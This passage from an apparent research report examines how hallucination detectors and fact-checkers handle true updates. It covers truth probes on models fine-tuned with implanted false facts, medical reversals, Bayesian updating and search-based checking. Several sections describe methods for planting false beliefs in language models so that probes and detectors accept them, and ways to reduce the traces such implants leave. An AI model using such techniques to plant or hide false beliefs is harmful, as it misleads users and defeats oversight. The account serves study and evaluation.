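After this update, a detector that relied on the model's memory would wrongly flag the sentence "Milan is in Italy", a fact that nobody meant to change. News usually concerns people and places with ordinary names, so it probably resembles the name-like case. Kaplan and colleagues scored answers and did not run detectors, but a sampling detector uses the same kind of answers. They also suggest that some of the old knowledge may still be in the weights, with only the model's ability to retrieve it damaged. If so, a probe might detect a fact that the model can no longer state.

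### Twenty-four false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how thoroughly a model comes to believe a new fact. They implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and grouped them by how plausible the model would have found them beforehand.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
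| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022. |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024. |

Each fact came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. The researchers then compared three ways of getting it into the model:

- For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts that argued for the fact as convincingly as possible, and used the one that worked best.
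- For direct editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and used a method called AlphaEdit, which alters a layer's weights so that a subject leads to a new answer.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they had a model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted. They then trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

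The first tests checked whether the model used an implanted fact without being asked about it directly. One egregious fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both prompting and SDF made the model rely on the implanted facts in tasks like these, though egregious facts were the main exception. Direct editing mostly failed. A judge model discarded ambiguous replies, so the reported rates exclude them.

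Other tests challenged the implanted beliefs by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the error in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and having another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted beliefs often collapsed, while SDF beliefs mostly held, except for some of the egregious ones. The model that had learned inverse-cube gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text. More reasoning made little difference. In tests on Qwen3-32B, the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

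These results suggest that a sampling detector would pass any implanted answer the model gives consistently, whether true or false, although Slocum and colleagues didn't test such a detector. But the implanted answers typically took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 training documents, so a developer who fine-tunes on only a few articles about a true update might get a mixture of old and new answers, which semantic entropy penalises.

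### What the probes read

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard truthfulness probe on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, using activations from layer 35 of the edited model. They then applied it to two-option questions about each implanted fact. An implant counted as successful on a question only if the probe classified the false option as true and the original, correct one as false.

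Facts implanted by prompting and by SDF both passed this test at high rates, except for the most egregious ones. This shows that a prompt can make a probe classify a false claim as true, which partly answers a question that Tran's experiments left open. A fabricated article about Piastri might therefore work as well as a true one about Norris, at least if it were as persuasive as the best of 20 prompts.

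When the researchers added the instruction to distrust recent training, the probe's acceptance of prompted facts dropped more than its acceptance of SDF facts. A probe's output for the same claim can therefore depend on how the developer supplied the update and on what else the prompt contains.

These readings come from an easier task than most detectors face. The model saw both options, and the probe scored a statement ending in a letter such as "B", whereas a detector usually has to score one claim on its own. When the claims appeared in ordinary chat replies, the probe accepted many of the false ones even in the unedited model, so its readings in that format are much less informative.

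For the second, adversarial kind of probe, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that needed no implanting. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods for every implantation method. The exceptions were SDF facts, where it missed all five after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

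| How the fact got in | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | reads most as true, except egregious facts | identifies them as false |
| Direct editing | no comparable success | identifies them as false |
| SDF | reads most as true, except egregious facts | misses all after-cutoff facts and three of five before-cutoff facts |

Unfamiliar truths resemble the after-cutoff class, and correct updates are probably closer to the before-cutoff class. If SDF affects true facts the same way it affects the false ones in these classes, it should make an ordinary probe classify both unfamiliar truths and correct updates as true. The probe would also classify the outdated answer as false, which is what a user wants.

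After SDF, developers can no longer use the probe to check whether the training documents are true. If the developer's documents had named Piastri, the probe would probably have scored Piastri as true. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying that it was false, and this weakened the model's belief only in egregious facts. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none also made no clear difference. A high reading after SDF is therefore evidence that the model has absorbed the documents, but it does little to show that they were right.

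### Real events that seemed less likely than false ones

Slocum and colleagues qualify the after-cutoff results in a footnote. The newsworthy events they picked tended to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime. The regime's survival seemed more plausible to the model than its fall, so even the unedited Llama often favored the false version. It also refused to answer about half of these questions on the grounds that the events came after its cutoff, while the fine-tuned models refused about 20%. The published rates exclude refusals.

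This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can rate a plausible falsehood as more likely than a surprising truth before it is updated. A detector built on the unedited model's expectations would tend to rate "the uprising failed" as more likely to be true. The evidence covers only five events, and the paper's list of false versions is confusing because it describes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, for example, roughly as they happened.

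Plausibility also predicts how well SDF works. The probability the unedited model gave the false option accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of the researchers' measures. The after-cutoff falsehoods may have been easy to implant because the model already gave them a high probability. Maduro's capture was very unexpected, so a developer may need more documents to teach it than the after-cutoff results suggest. More documents did help with the least plausible facts, so this difficulty can probably be reduced.

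### Marks left by the training

Fine-tuning on a single subject also makes the model mention that subject too readily. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned one model on a false account of how the ALS drug Relyvrio won approval in the United States. The model then mentioned the drug in answers about health policy and career choices.

The subject of the implanted fact also shows up in the model's activations on unrelated text. The researchers ran 2,000 ordinary web texts through a small Qwen model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences in its activations. When they translated that average difference into words, many of the words related to the implanted fact. Adding more of that difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled the training documents.

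Such a mark shows only that somebody trained the model on this subject, but a detector could easily treat it as a sign of falsehood. In one test, the researchers told the models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. In another, they called the new information true. The models mentioned the implanted fact at similar rates in both tests. If a developer had taught the model about Norris's title in this way, the model might well give the correct update when asked what false information it had learned.

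The adversarial probe caught more of the before-cutoff falsehoods when Slocum and colleagues removed the 20 implanted true facts from its training data. Every implanted fact left in that data was false, so the probe could use any feature of recently implanted material as a clue to falsehood. A probe trained this way might therefore flag a true update. An obvious precaution is to include in the probe's training data true facts that the model learned from the same kind of document.

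Even the original adversarial probe may have relied partly on style. The researchers examined a similar probe using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. The probe used some features related to false statements, but it also treated hypothetical scenarios as evidence against a claim and signs of normality as evidence for it. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the researchers suspect that the probe exploited this. They accept that distinguishing an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Real reports of an upset would also contain many words for surprise, so a similar probe might rate a true update as less likely to be true because journalists had found it remarkable.

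Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced these marks. Starting each document with a fixed label that the model wasn't trained to predict also reduced them, and taught the model to bring up the fact mainly when the label appeared. Some marks remained even with both measures.

### A probe that stays fixed while the model changes

A company that updates its model may keep using the probe it built for the old version. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested a probe on models fine-tuned after it was built. They generated four sets of documents about why people use AI assistants and fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-32B on them. The first set described most users as wanting to help others, the second as wanting to exploit others, the third as pursuing legitimate goals of their own, and the fourth as simply wanting to finish a task. Each set covered the same 1,625 scenarios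 in about 12,000 training documents.

Kumar and colleagues fitted the probe on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, along with the negations of both. They then applied it unchanged to the copies, which had been fine-tuned on a quite different subject. In each copy, the probe scored claims from that copy's own documents as truer than the competing claims, and the result held when the researchers negated the claims.

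Users can have only one predominant motive, so at most one of the four accounts can be right, yet the probe gave higher scores to whichever account the copy had learned. This is good evidence that a frozen probe's scores follow the training documents, regardless of their content. It is weaker evidence about a working detector, because one claim can score higher than another and still be classified as false. Claims about users' motives are also vaguer than the name of a champion, and the original model may not have learned a firm answer about them.

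It is unclear how much a model must be fine-tuned on new facts before a probe's output changes. In the same study, the models' stated beliefs shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text. A small share of articles about an event might therefore be enough to update a model's answers, but that test didn't measure the probe's output.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

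SDF requires a new round of training for every fact or set of facts, which is too slow for daily news. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe anything placed in a marked section of its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and several hundred documents for each. They put each fact in the marked section and trained the model to write the documents that followed. They also included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the marker as a sign of falsehood.

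A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time before the training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. It abandoned its beliefs when challenged more often than models trained on a single fact by SDF did.

To look inside the model, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens in ReDeEP, it turns activations from the middle of the model into words, but it first applies a fitted matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates how a change at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer:

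$$\text{word scores at layer }\ell = W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation and $W$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. They fitted the lens once, on the original model, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up while each model answered. The original model showed many more of these words when the marked section contained a false fact than when the section was missing. The trained model showed about as few for a false fact as for a true one.

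When the original model retrieves a correct article that contradicts its knowledge, the article could bring up the same words for falsehood as a fabricated one. Fine-tuning on new facts might remove that reaction, but it would do so for fabricated articles too, and a detector based on these words would then miss them.

The exception was facts from after the cutoff, which the trained model often attributed to the prompt instead of stating as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure, but for a news service it would be closer to a success, because the reader learns where the claim came from. A second stage of training rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, which raised the measured belief further. Sutradhar and Roger warn, however, that training against their own measure makes the results harder to trust.

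They also measured how likely models were to call 24 real and 24 fictional entities "real". Models trained on one fact by ordinary SDF became worse at separating the two groups, while the model trained to believe its prompt kept most of this ability. A detector that asks a model whether a person or place exists might therefore become less reliable after SDF, even on subjects the update didn't cover.

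### From implanted falsehoods to true updates

Nearly all the evidence from inside these models concerns implanted falsehoods. Researchers use them to control what a model believes during safety tests, and because a false fact makes it easy to tell the new belief from the old. Gekhman and colleagues chose to teach their model real facts, but they measured its answers and not its activations. The claim that SDF would make a probe accept a true update is therefore an inference.

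The inference seems reasonable when a true update and a false one are equally plausible to the model beforehand. But a true update usually fits with other recent facts that the model may also learn, whereas a false one can conflict with them.

The 20 true facts in the adversarial test come closest to direct evidence. The researchers implanted them using the same kind of documents as for the false ones and report that the probe classified them accurately. But the researchers had labelled these facts as true when they trained the probe, and if the model already knew the facts, implanting them did not update it. A stronger test would teach one copy of a model that Norris won the title and another that Piastri did, using the same number of documents in the same style. If a probe trained before this fine-tuning classified "Norris" as true in the first copy and "Piastri" as true in the second,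 it would no longer wrongly flag the correct update, but it would be no better at distinguishing true updates from false ones.

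## Fact-checking findings that overturn scientific consensus

A finding that contradicts accepted science is harder to check than a new championship result, which every reliable source reports by the next morning. The old view fills the training data and most of the searchable literature, while the new finding may rest on a single paper. Most claims against a consensus also turn out to be wrong, so a checker that flags them is often right. The difficulty is identifying the correct findings that it flags by mistake.

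### Updating in odds

One way to do this is to treat the consensus as a prior, meaning the probability that the claim is true before anyone looks at the new evidence $E$. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the update:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid E)}{P(\text{false}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{true})}{P(E\mid\text{false})}.$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim has a prior of 2%, and each new study has a likelihood ratio of 20. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

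| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability | Checker that uses only memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/49 ≈ 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| One study | 20/49 ≈ 0.41 | 29% | 2% |
| Two independent studies | 400/49 ≈ 8.16 | 89% | 2% |

After one study, the claim is still probably wrong, since about 71 of 100 such claims would be false. A checker that flagged all 100 would have a precision of 71%, even though it would also flag the 29 or so that are true. Doubt is justified at this point, but a flat verdict of "false" is not. After the second study, the same flag would be wrong 89% of the time. The checker that uses only memory gives the claim a 2% chance of being true in every row. That score is reasonable before the studies exist, but it later leads to a false alarm because the checker ignores them.

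This calculation holds only if the second study is independent of the first. If the second study reuses the first study's data or shares its flaw, the second study's likelihood ratio might be only 2, and the probability would rise to 45% instead of 89%.

A checker must also count the old evidence only once, because the 2% prior already reflects the older studies. Suppose it starts from that prior and reads the first new study, which raises the probability to 29%. If it then retrieves an old paper and treats it as new evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is false, the probability falls to 4%. A language model could easily make this mistake, because it learned the old literature in training and then finds the same papers when it searches.

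### How often accepted medicine changes

The best-documented cases come from medicine, where a randomized trial that overturns a standard practice is called a medical reversal. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, counted 396 reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reviewed 1,542 randomized trials from ten years of high-impact oncology journals. Of these, 495 tested established practices, and 64 of the 495 were reversals, or 13% of that group and 4% of all the trials.

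A prior of 2% would therefore be too low for a claim that an upcoming trial of an established cancer treatment will find that it doesn't work. One study with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises a prior of 13% to a probability of 75%. The 13% may be too high for practices in general, since researchers probably choose to test the ones they have reason to doubt.

A trial that overturns consensus can itself be refuted. The oncology study began with 68 candidate reversals. Systematic reviews confirmed 20 and refuted four. Three others had inconclusive meta-analyses, and the remaining 41 had no meta-analysis.

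### What models remember of older medicine

Nobody seems to have published the rate at which hallucination detectors wrongly flag true claims that overturn a scientific consensus. Several studies have instead tested whether models give outdated answers to medical questions, which shows how often a fact-checking model would be wrong if it relied on what it learned in training.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) takes its questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question and are often updated. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 had changed verdict between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but the 2019 update concluded that they may help a little.

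Most of these changes were between "not enough information" and a definite verdict. The published totals imply that 237 questions gained a definite verdict and 160 lost one. Only about 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted".

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models for the current verdict without giving them any documents. The models gave the outdated verdict 32–41% of the time, but random guessing among three labels would produce it a third of the time. GPT-4o scored somewhat higher when graded against the old verdicts than the new ones (F1 of 34.1 versus 31.1), while Llama 3.3 scored lower (26.7 versus 34.1). This is weak evidence that the models had firmly learned the outdated verdicts, since they may not have learned either verdict well.

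Old findings might dominate because they appear more often in training data. Vladika and colleagues counted how often each review's title appeared in the public training data of the model OLMo 2. The earliest reviews appeared most often, because they had had the longest time to spread across the web. Training cutoffs don't explain the problem, since the great majority of the newest verdicts came out before 2023, the year the models' training data ended.

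Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about changes in clinical guidelines. Each offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15%, and the other two wrong answers combined 3%. It chose the outdated answer about ten times as often as each of the other wrong answers on average, which is hard to explain by guessing.

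Guan and colleagues also found that the models' accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoffs. Like Vladika and colleagues, they suggest that newer medical knowledge appears less often in training data.

### When the new evidence is in the prompt

*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases for which the World Health Organization changed its recommendation between its 2015 and 2024 guidelines. Seven physicians rated the answers. Agreement with the 2024 guideline was 51% when GPT-4 had no access to it and 91% when it did.

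*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, based on 1,709 real guideline revisions. The test gave 14 models an old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5 judged whether each response recognised the change, was clinically correct and included every part of the revision.

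| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Qwen3-4B more often left out a condition or misstated the strength of a recommendation than kept outdated content. Outdated content remained in 5.9% of its responses, and an instruction to put the new evidence first lowered this to 4.3%. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the responses and judged 144 to be incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect. A checker would be right to flag those 61, even if they cited the newest guideline.

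Guidelines are an easy case because an official body has already weighed the evidence. Models may accept findings too readily when they have to assess raw studies themselves. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and Sun, 2025) gave models the same studies that experts had used in 100 reviews. Unlike the experts, every model lacked scepticism toward low-quality findings.

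In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models one experimental result at a time and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. The factor by which the model's odds changed is the likelihood ratio it implicitly assigned to each result. The models tended to change their odds by more than the results justified. If a model doubled every update on the logarithmic scale, it would treat a study with a likelihood ratio of 20 as if the ratio were 400, and raise a probability of 2% to 89%.

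The same models' probabilities were also too low overall. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well (AUROC 0.737 and 0.752), but their probabilities were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than answering 50% every time. This may be partly because exactly half the hypotheses in the test were true. The same scepticism could be sensible in real research, where a smaller share of hypotheses may be true. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but worsened their ranking.

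The results suggest that a checker can be too likely to reject a hypothesis before it reads a study and too likely to accept it afterwards, although none of these hypotheses was chosen because it challenged a consensus.

### Retracted papers

Retractions also correct the scientific record, but a model's training data may still contain many texts that cite a retracted paper as sound. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B labeled 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B labeled 84% that way, and DeepSeek R1 70B labeled 88%.

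A checker that relied on these answers would wrongly flag most true reports of a retraction. The models' output often included the explanation that nothing in the text mentioned a retraction, which suggests that they used the abstract rather than information from training. The errors may therefore not come from a firm belief that the papers were sound.

The models rarely made the reverse error, reporting a retraction in only 0.11% of their usable answers about unretracted articles. But when Thelwall asked them whether the full articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, they reported such errors in most. Gemma 3 did so for at least 97% of the articles in every journal. Thelwall checked some of these claims by hand and found that some were wrong and others concerned trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point. In 30 articles he found two plausible cases, and could not be sure of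 either.

Asking a model to look for flaws in a paper is a poor way to judge a surprising finding if the model finds clear errors in nearly every paper. The errors it finds are then almost no evidence against any particular paper, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

A retraction removes a paper's support for its conclusion but doesn't prove the conclusion false, so the odds that the conclusion is true should return to roughly where they were before the paper appeared.

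### One changed verdict, step by step

Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRAG*, describe a checker that weighs medical studies by quality. A language model grades each retrieved paper on an 11-point checklist of research methods, which gives a quality score between 0 and 1. The checker then reduces the weight of papers whose text repeats what it has already read. It adds up the weights of the papers that support the claim ($H_S$), refute it ($H_R$) or do neither ($H_N$), and computes

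$$\text{score}=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{H_S+\lambda}{H_R+\lambda}-\alpha\ln(1+H_N)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted on other claims. The checker accepts a claim if its score passes a threshold between 0.5 and 0.95. The threshold is higher for bolder claims and rises as more papers accumulate.

Vladika and colleagues asked language models whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature infants. A 2014 Cochrane review concluded that they did and called for a change in practice. The 2023 update rated the evidence as low to moderate in certainty and asked for further large trials, so the verdict changed from "supported" to "not enough information". Mistral 24B still answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical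 Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that rationales like this, which rely on evidence that was valid under earlier standards, make outdated recommendations harder to spot.

To extend the case to a full reversal, suppose a rigorous trial then finds no benefit. The trial and the settings are invented: a weight of 0.8 for each review and 0.9 for the trial, $\lambda=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and a threshold of 0.7.

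| Retrieved evidence | "Probiotics reduce the risk" | "Probiotics do not reduce the risk" |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 review | 0.90, accepted | 0.10, rejected |
| 2014 and 2023 reviews | 0.83, accepted | 0.06, rejected |
| 2023 review only | 0.36, rejected | 0.36, rejected |
| Both reviews and the new trial | 0.33, rejected | 0.38, rejected |
| 2023 review and the new trial | 0.05, rejected | 0.85, accepted |

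In 2014 the checker is right to reject the claim that probiotics don't work, given the evidence at the time. In 2023 it still accepts the old claim that they work, because it counts two versions of the same Cochrane review as separate papers. Removing the version that Cochrane has replaced corrects the error.

Keeping the replaced review in the evidence does more harm after the trial, because the checker then accepts neither claim. Mohole and colleagues scored any verdict short of support as "invalid", so the correct new finding would count as a false claim. Without the old review, the new finding passes at 0.85, although a threshold of 0.9 for bold claims would still reject it.

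A second trial of the same weight would raise 0.85 only to 0.91. The formula adds the weights before taking the logarithm, so each further study counts for less, whereas under Bayes' rule each independent study multiplies the odds. The reduction for repeated text could make this worse, because a replication tends to describe its methods in much the same words as the original. But the reduction helps a new finding when dozens of older papers repeat one another.

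Mohole and colleagues tested the real system on 100 claims, giving it the evidence from four successive stages of the research on each one. Its macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for valid and invalid claims, rose from 0.53 at the first stage to 0.65 at the last. The best competing method at each stage scored between 0.40 and 0.53. But most of the claims came from retracted papers, and invalid claims outnumbered valid ones by about 20 to 1. The test set therefore had only about five valid claims, far too few to estimate how often the system rejects a correct finding.

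### Is a cautious checker unfair to new findings?

One position is that a checker should report the weight of the current evidence and change its verdict as new studies arrive. The main argument is that most claims against a consensus are wrong, and a checker that readily accepted them would be easy to exploit. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) demonstrates the danger with a custom version of ChatGPT. Given a collection of fringe physics papers from the website viXra and instructions for using them, the chatbot presented fringe ideas as mainstream science.

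Resisting pressure also helps when the pressure contains no evidence. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not adopt false balance on climate science when a user signalled doubt. This is the correct response under Bayes' rule, because a user's doubt is about equally likely whether or not the science is right.

The opposing view is that this approach systematically disadvantages correct new findings. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that a model trained on published papers takes the consensus as its prior and is biased against ideas that differ too much from it. Its example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which an established theorem ruled out for periodic crystals. The material turned out not to be periodic, so the theorem and the observation were both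 correct, but a checker could easily have called the observation impossible.

With a prior of one in 10,000, a true claim needs four independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, to reach a probability of 94%. After three it is still at 44%. Every true claim that starts from such a prior is improbable at first, and so are the far more numerous false claims that look the same at the time. Unless a checker has better evidence, it cannot avoid flagging the true claims without also letting the false ones through.

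The objection is stronger against checkers that fail to update properly. A checker will be slow to accept a correct finding that the evidence now supports if it relies only on memory, counts the old literature twice, keeps replaced reviews or raises its threshold as papers accumulate. LLM judges add to the problem, since they were most likely to override a reference on stable science questions. Reporting the weight of the evidence is therefore the better policy, but an existing checker that retrieves studies may still not be doing this.

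Giving priority to recent papers is a partial remedy. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) recommends it and cites a system whose macro F1 improved by 15% when it took time into account. However, a simple preference for recency would also favour new mistakes. One of the four date-based ranking methods tested in *Time-Aware Evidence Ranking for Fact-Checking* (2020) ranks only evidence published up to the day of the claim, which could hide every later replication of a new finding.

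A checker also needs to judge how strong the evidence is, and asking a language model may not work. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open models on clinical claims with known evidence grades. The claims included 395 medical reversals, which were labelled false but kept the strong grade each practice had before a trial overturned it. When asked to state the grades, the models did no better than chance. A probe on their activations did better (median AUROC 0.718), but it relied largely on the wording of the claims and failed to transfer to other medical topics or grading systems.

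## Checking claims by search instead of memory

A search-based checker compares each claim with the pages it finds, so a model's outdated knowledge should no longer decide the verdict. But a language model usually writes the queries, reads the pages and gives the verdict, and what it learned in training can affect each step. Search also adds errors, because the right page may be missing and the pages it returns may be old or fake.

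### From a passage to a verdict

Many of these checkers follow the design of FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a text into short claims, retrieves passages about each one from a copy of Wikipedia, and has a model decide whether the passages support the claim. If $A_y$ is the set of claims in a text $y$ and $C$ is the reference collection, the score is the share of claims that the collection supports:

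$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[C\text{ supports }a].$$

SAFE (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) checks claims with Google Search and lets the model write several queries in a row, each informed by the results so far. On about 16,000 claims, it agreed with human annotators 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers sided with SAFE in 76. These figures don't show how it handles claims that are newer than its model. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) addresses the related task of answering questions about recent facts by putting search results into the prompt in date order, with the newest last.

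Suppose someone uses a model to check this passage in September 2026: "The prime minister has called for new global standards on AI. He took office in July." Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister that July. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, mentions Burnham's call for such standards. The model finished training while Starmer was in office. The table shows how its outdated information about who is prime minister could affect each step of checking the first sentence.

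| Step | Without the old belief | With the old belief |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | "Burnham has called for global AI standards." | "Starmer has called for global AI standards." |
| Write a query | "UK prime minister AI standards September 2026" | "Keir Starmer AI standards 2025" |
| Retrieve pages | Recent reports about Burnham | Older pages about Starmer |
| Compare | The reports support the claim. | A report that names Burnham looks like a mistake. |
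| Give a verdict | Supported | Not supported |

The first step is risky. A claim has to make sense on its own before anyone can look it up, so SAFE has a model replace vague references with names. If the passage never names the prime minister, the model may fill in the name from memory, and the resulting error can be hard to notice. If the model rewrote the second sentence as "Starmer took office in July", the checker would find that Starmer did take office in July 2024 and approve a true sentence using evidence about the wrong man.

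A query containing the wrong name will mostly find pages about that person. A model that thinks it is still 2025 may also add that year to its search, which would skew the results in a similar way. This is plausible, since models that judged citations from 2026 often objected that the year had not arrived yet. SAFE's repeated queries offer some protection, because an article about Starmer's resignation might appear in the first results and lead to a better second query.

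The checker may also not search at all. ChatGPT probably failed this way when it denied Maduro's capture. A checker that saves money by searching only when its model has low confidence will tend to skip the claims on which the model is most confidently out of date.

Retrieved pages can be as outdated as the model. FActScore's fixed copy of Wikipedia cannot support claims about events after the copy was made. A live search can, but pages with the old fact may outnumber those with the new one.

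For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, Full Fact's staff put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day. The answers were often accurate, but some presented old information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes several cases. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Starmer as prime minister. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, though it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, some correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others. Readers can't tell from an outdated answer alone whether the chatbot skipped the search, found an old page or disregarded a new one.

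Even with current pages, a checker can compare a claim with a wrong figure. According to TRT Haber, when Gemini was asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it took a running total of 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the total also included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer was too high. A checker that made the same mistake would wrongly flag the official figure. A model may also read the right page but disregard it, as several LLM judges did with references that contradicted their training.

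In their last step, FActScore and SAFE both label a claim as supported or not supported, so a true claim that no page covers yet gets the same label as an invented one. The human recheck of GPT-4o's labels for Fadeeva and colleagues showed that "not supported" labels can be unreliable even with web search.

If each of five steps has a 95% chance of handling a true update correctly, and one failure makes the verdict wrong, the checker approves $0.95^5\approx 77\%$ of true updates and wrongly flags the other 23%. This is only a rough estimate, because real steps aren't independent and a later step can sometimes correct an earlier one.

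### When the right evidence is already there

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how well a detector compares an answer with evidence when the search works perfectly. Their Scientist QA dataset has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them. For example, a question might ask which physicist made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, with Fermi and Einstein as the options. A model can get this wrong because it associates relativity so strongly with Einstein that it overlooks the "not".

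Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, and several detectors were tested on distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones. The table gives AUROC for some of the detectors. The last column covers only questions where separate checks showed that both relevant facts were available to the model.

| Detector | Information used | All questions | Both facts available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers | 0.528 | 0.518 |
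| SelfCheckGPT | Sampled answers | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| MiniCheck, unilateral | Scientists' profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Scientists' profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

On the full set, the six detectors that did not use evidence scored between 0.528 and 0.657, not far above chance. Hu and colleagues explain that the model was often confident in its wrong answers, so its samples agreed with each other. The same happens when the model has learned a fact that is now out of date.

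They also warn against reading 0.987 as a fair win over the other detectors. MiniCheck received complete and correct profiles of the scientists after Llama had answered, while the others had no such evidence, so the difference reflects the extra information as well as the method. The questions were also built from these profiles, so the evidence was sure to contain the deciding fact, whereas a web search might not find it. The score is best read as an estimate of what the comparison step can achieve when retrieval is perfect.

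The unilateral version of MiniCheck, which judging by its name considers only one side, did much worse than the version that contrasted the two candidates. This difference is relevant when facts change. A checker that reads only about Starmer could find plenty of pages calling him prime minister, and it would need a page about Burnham to detect that those pages are out of date.

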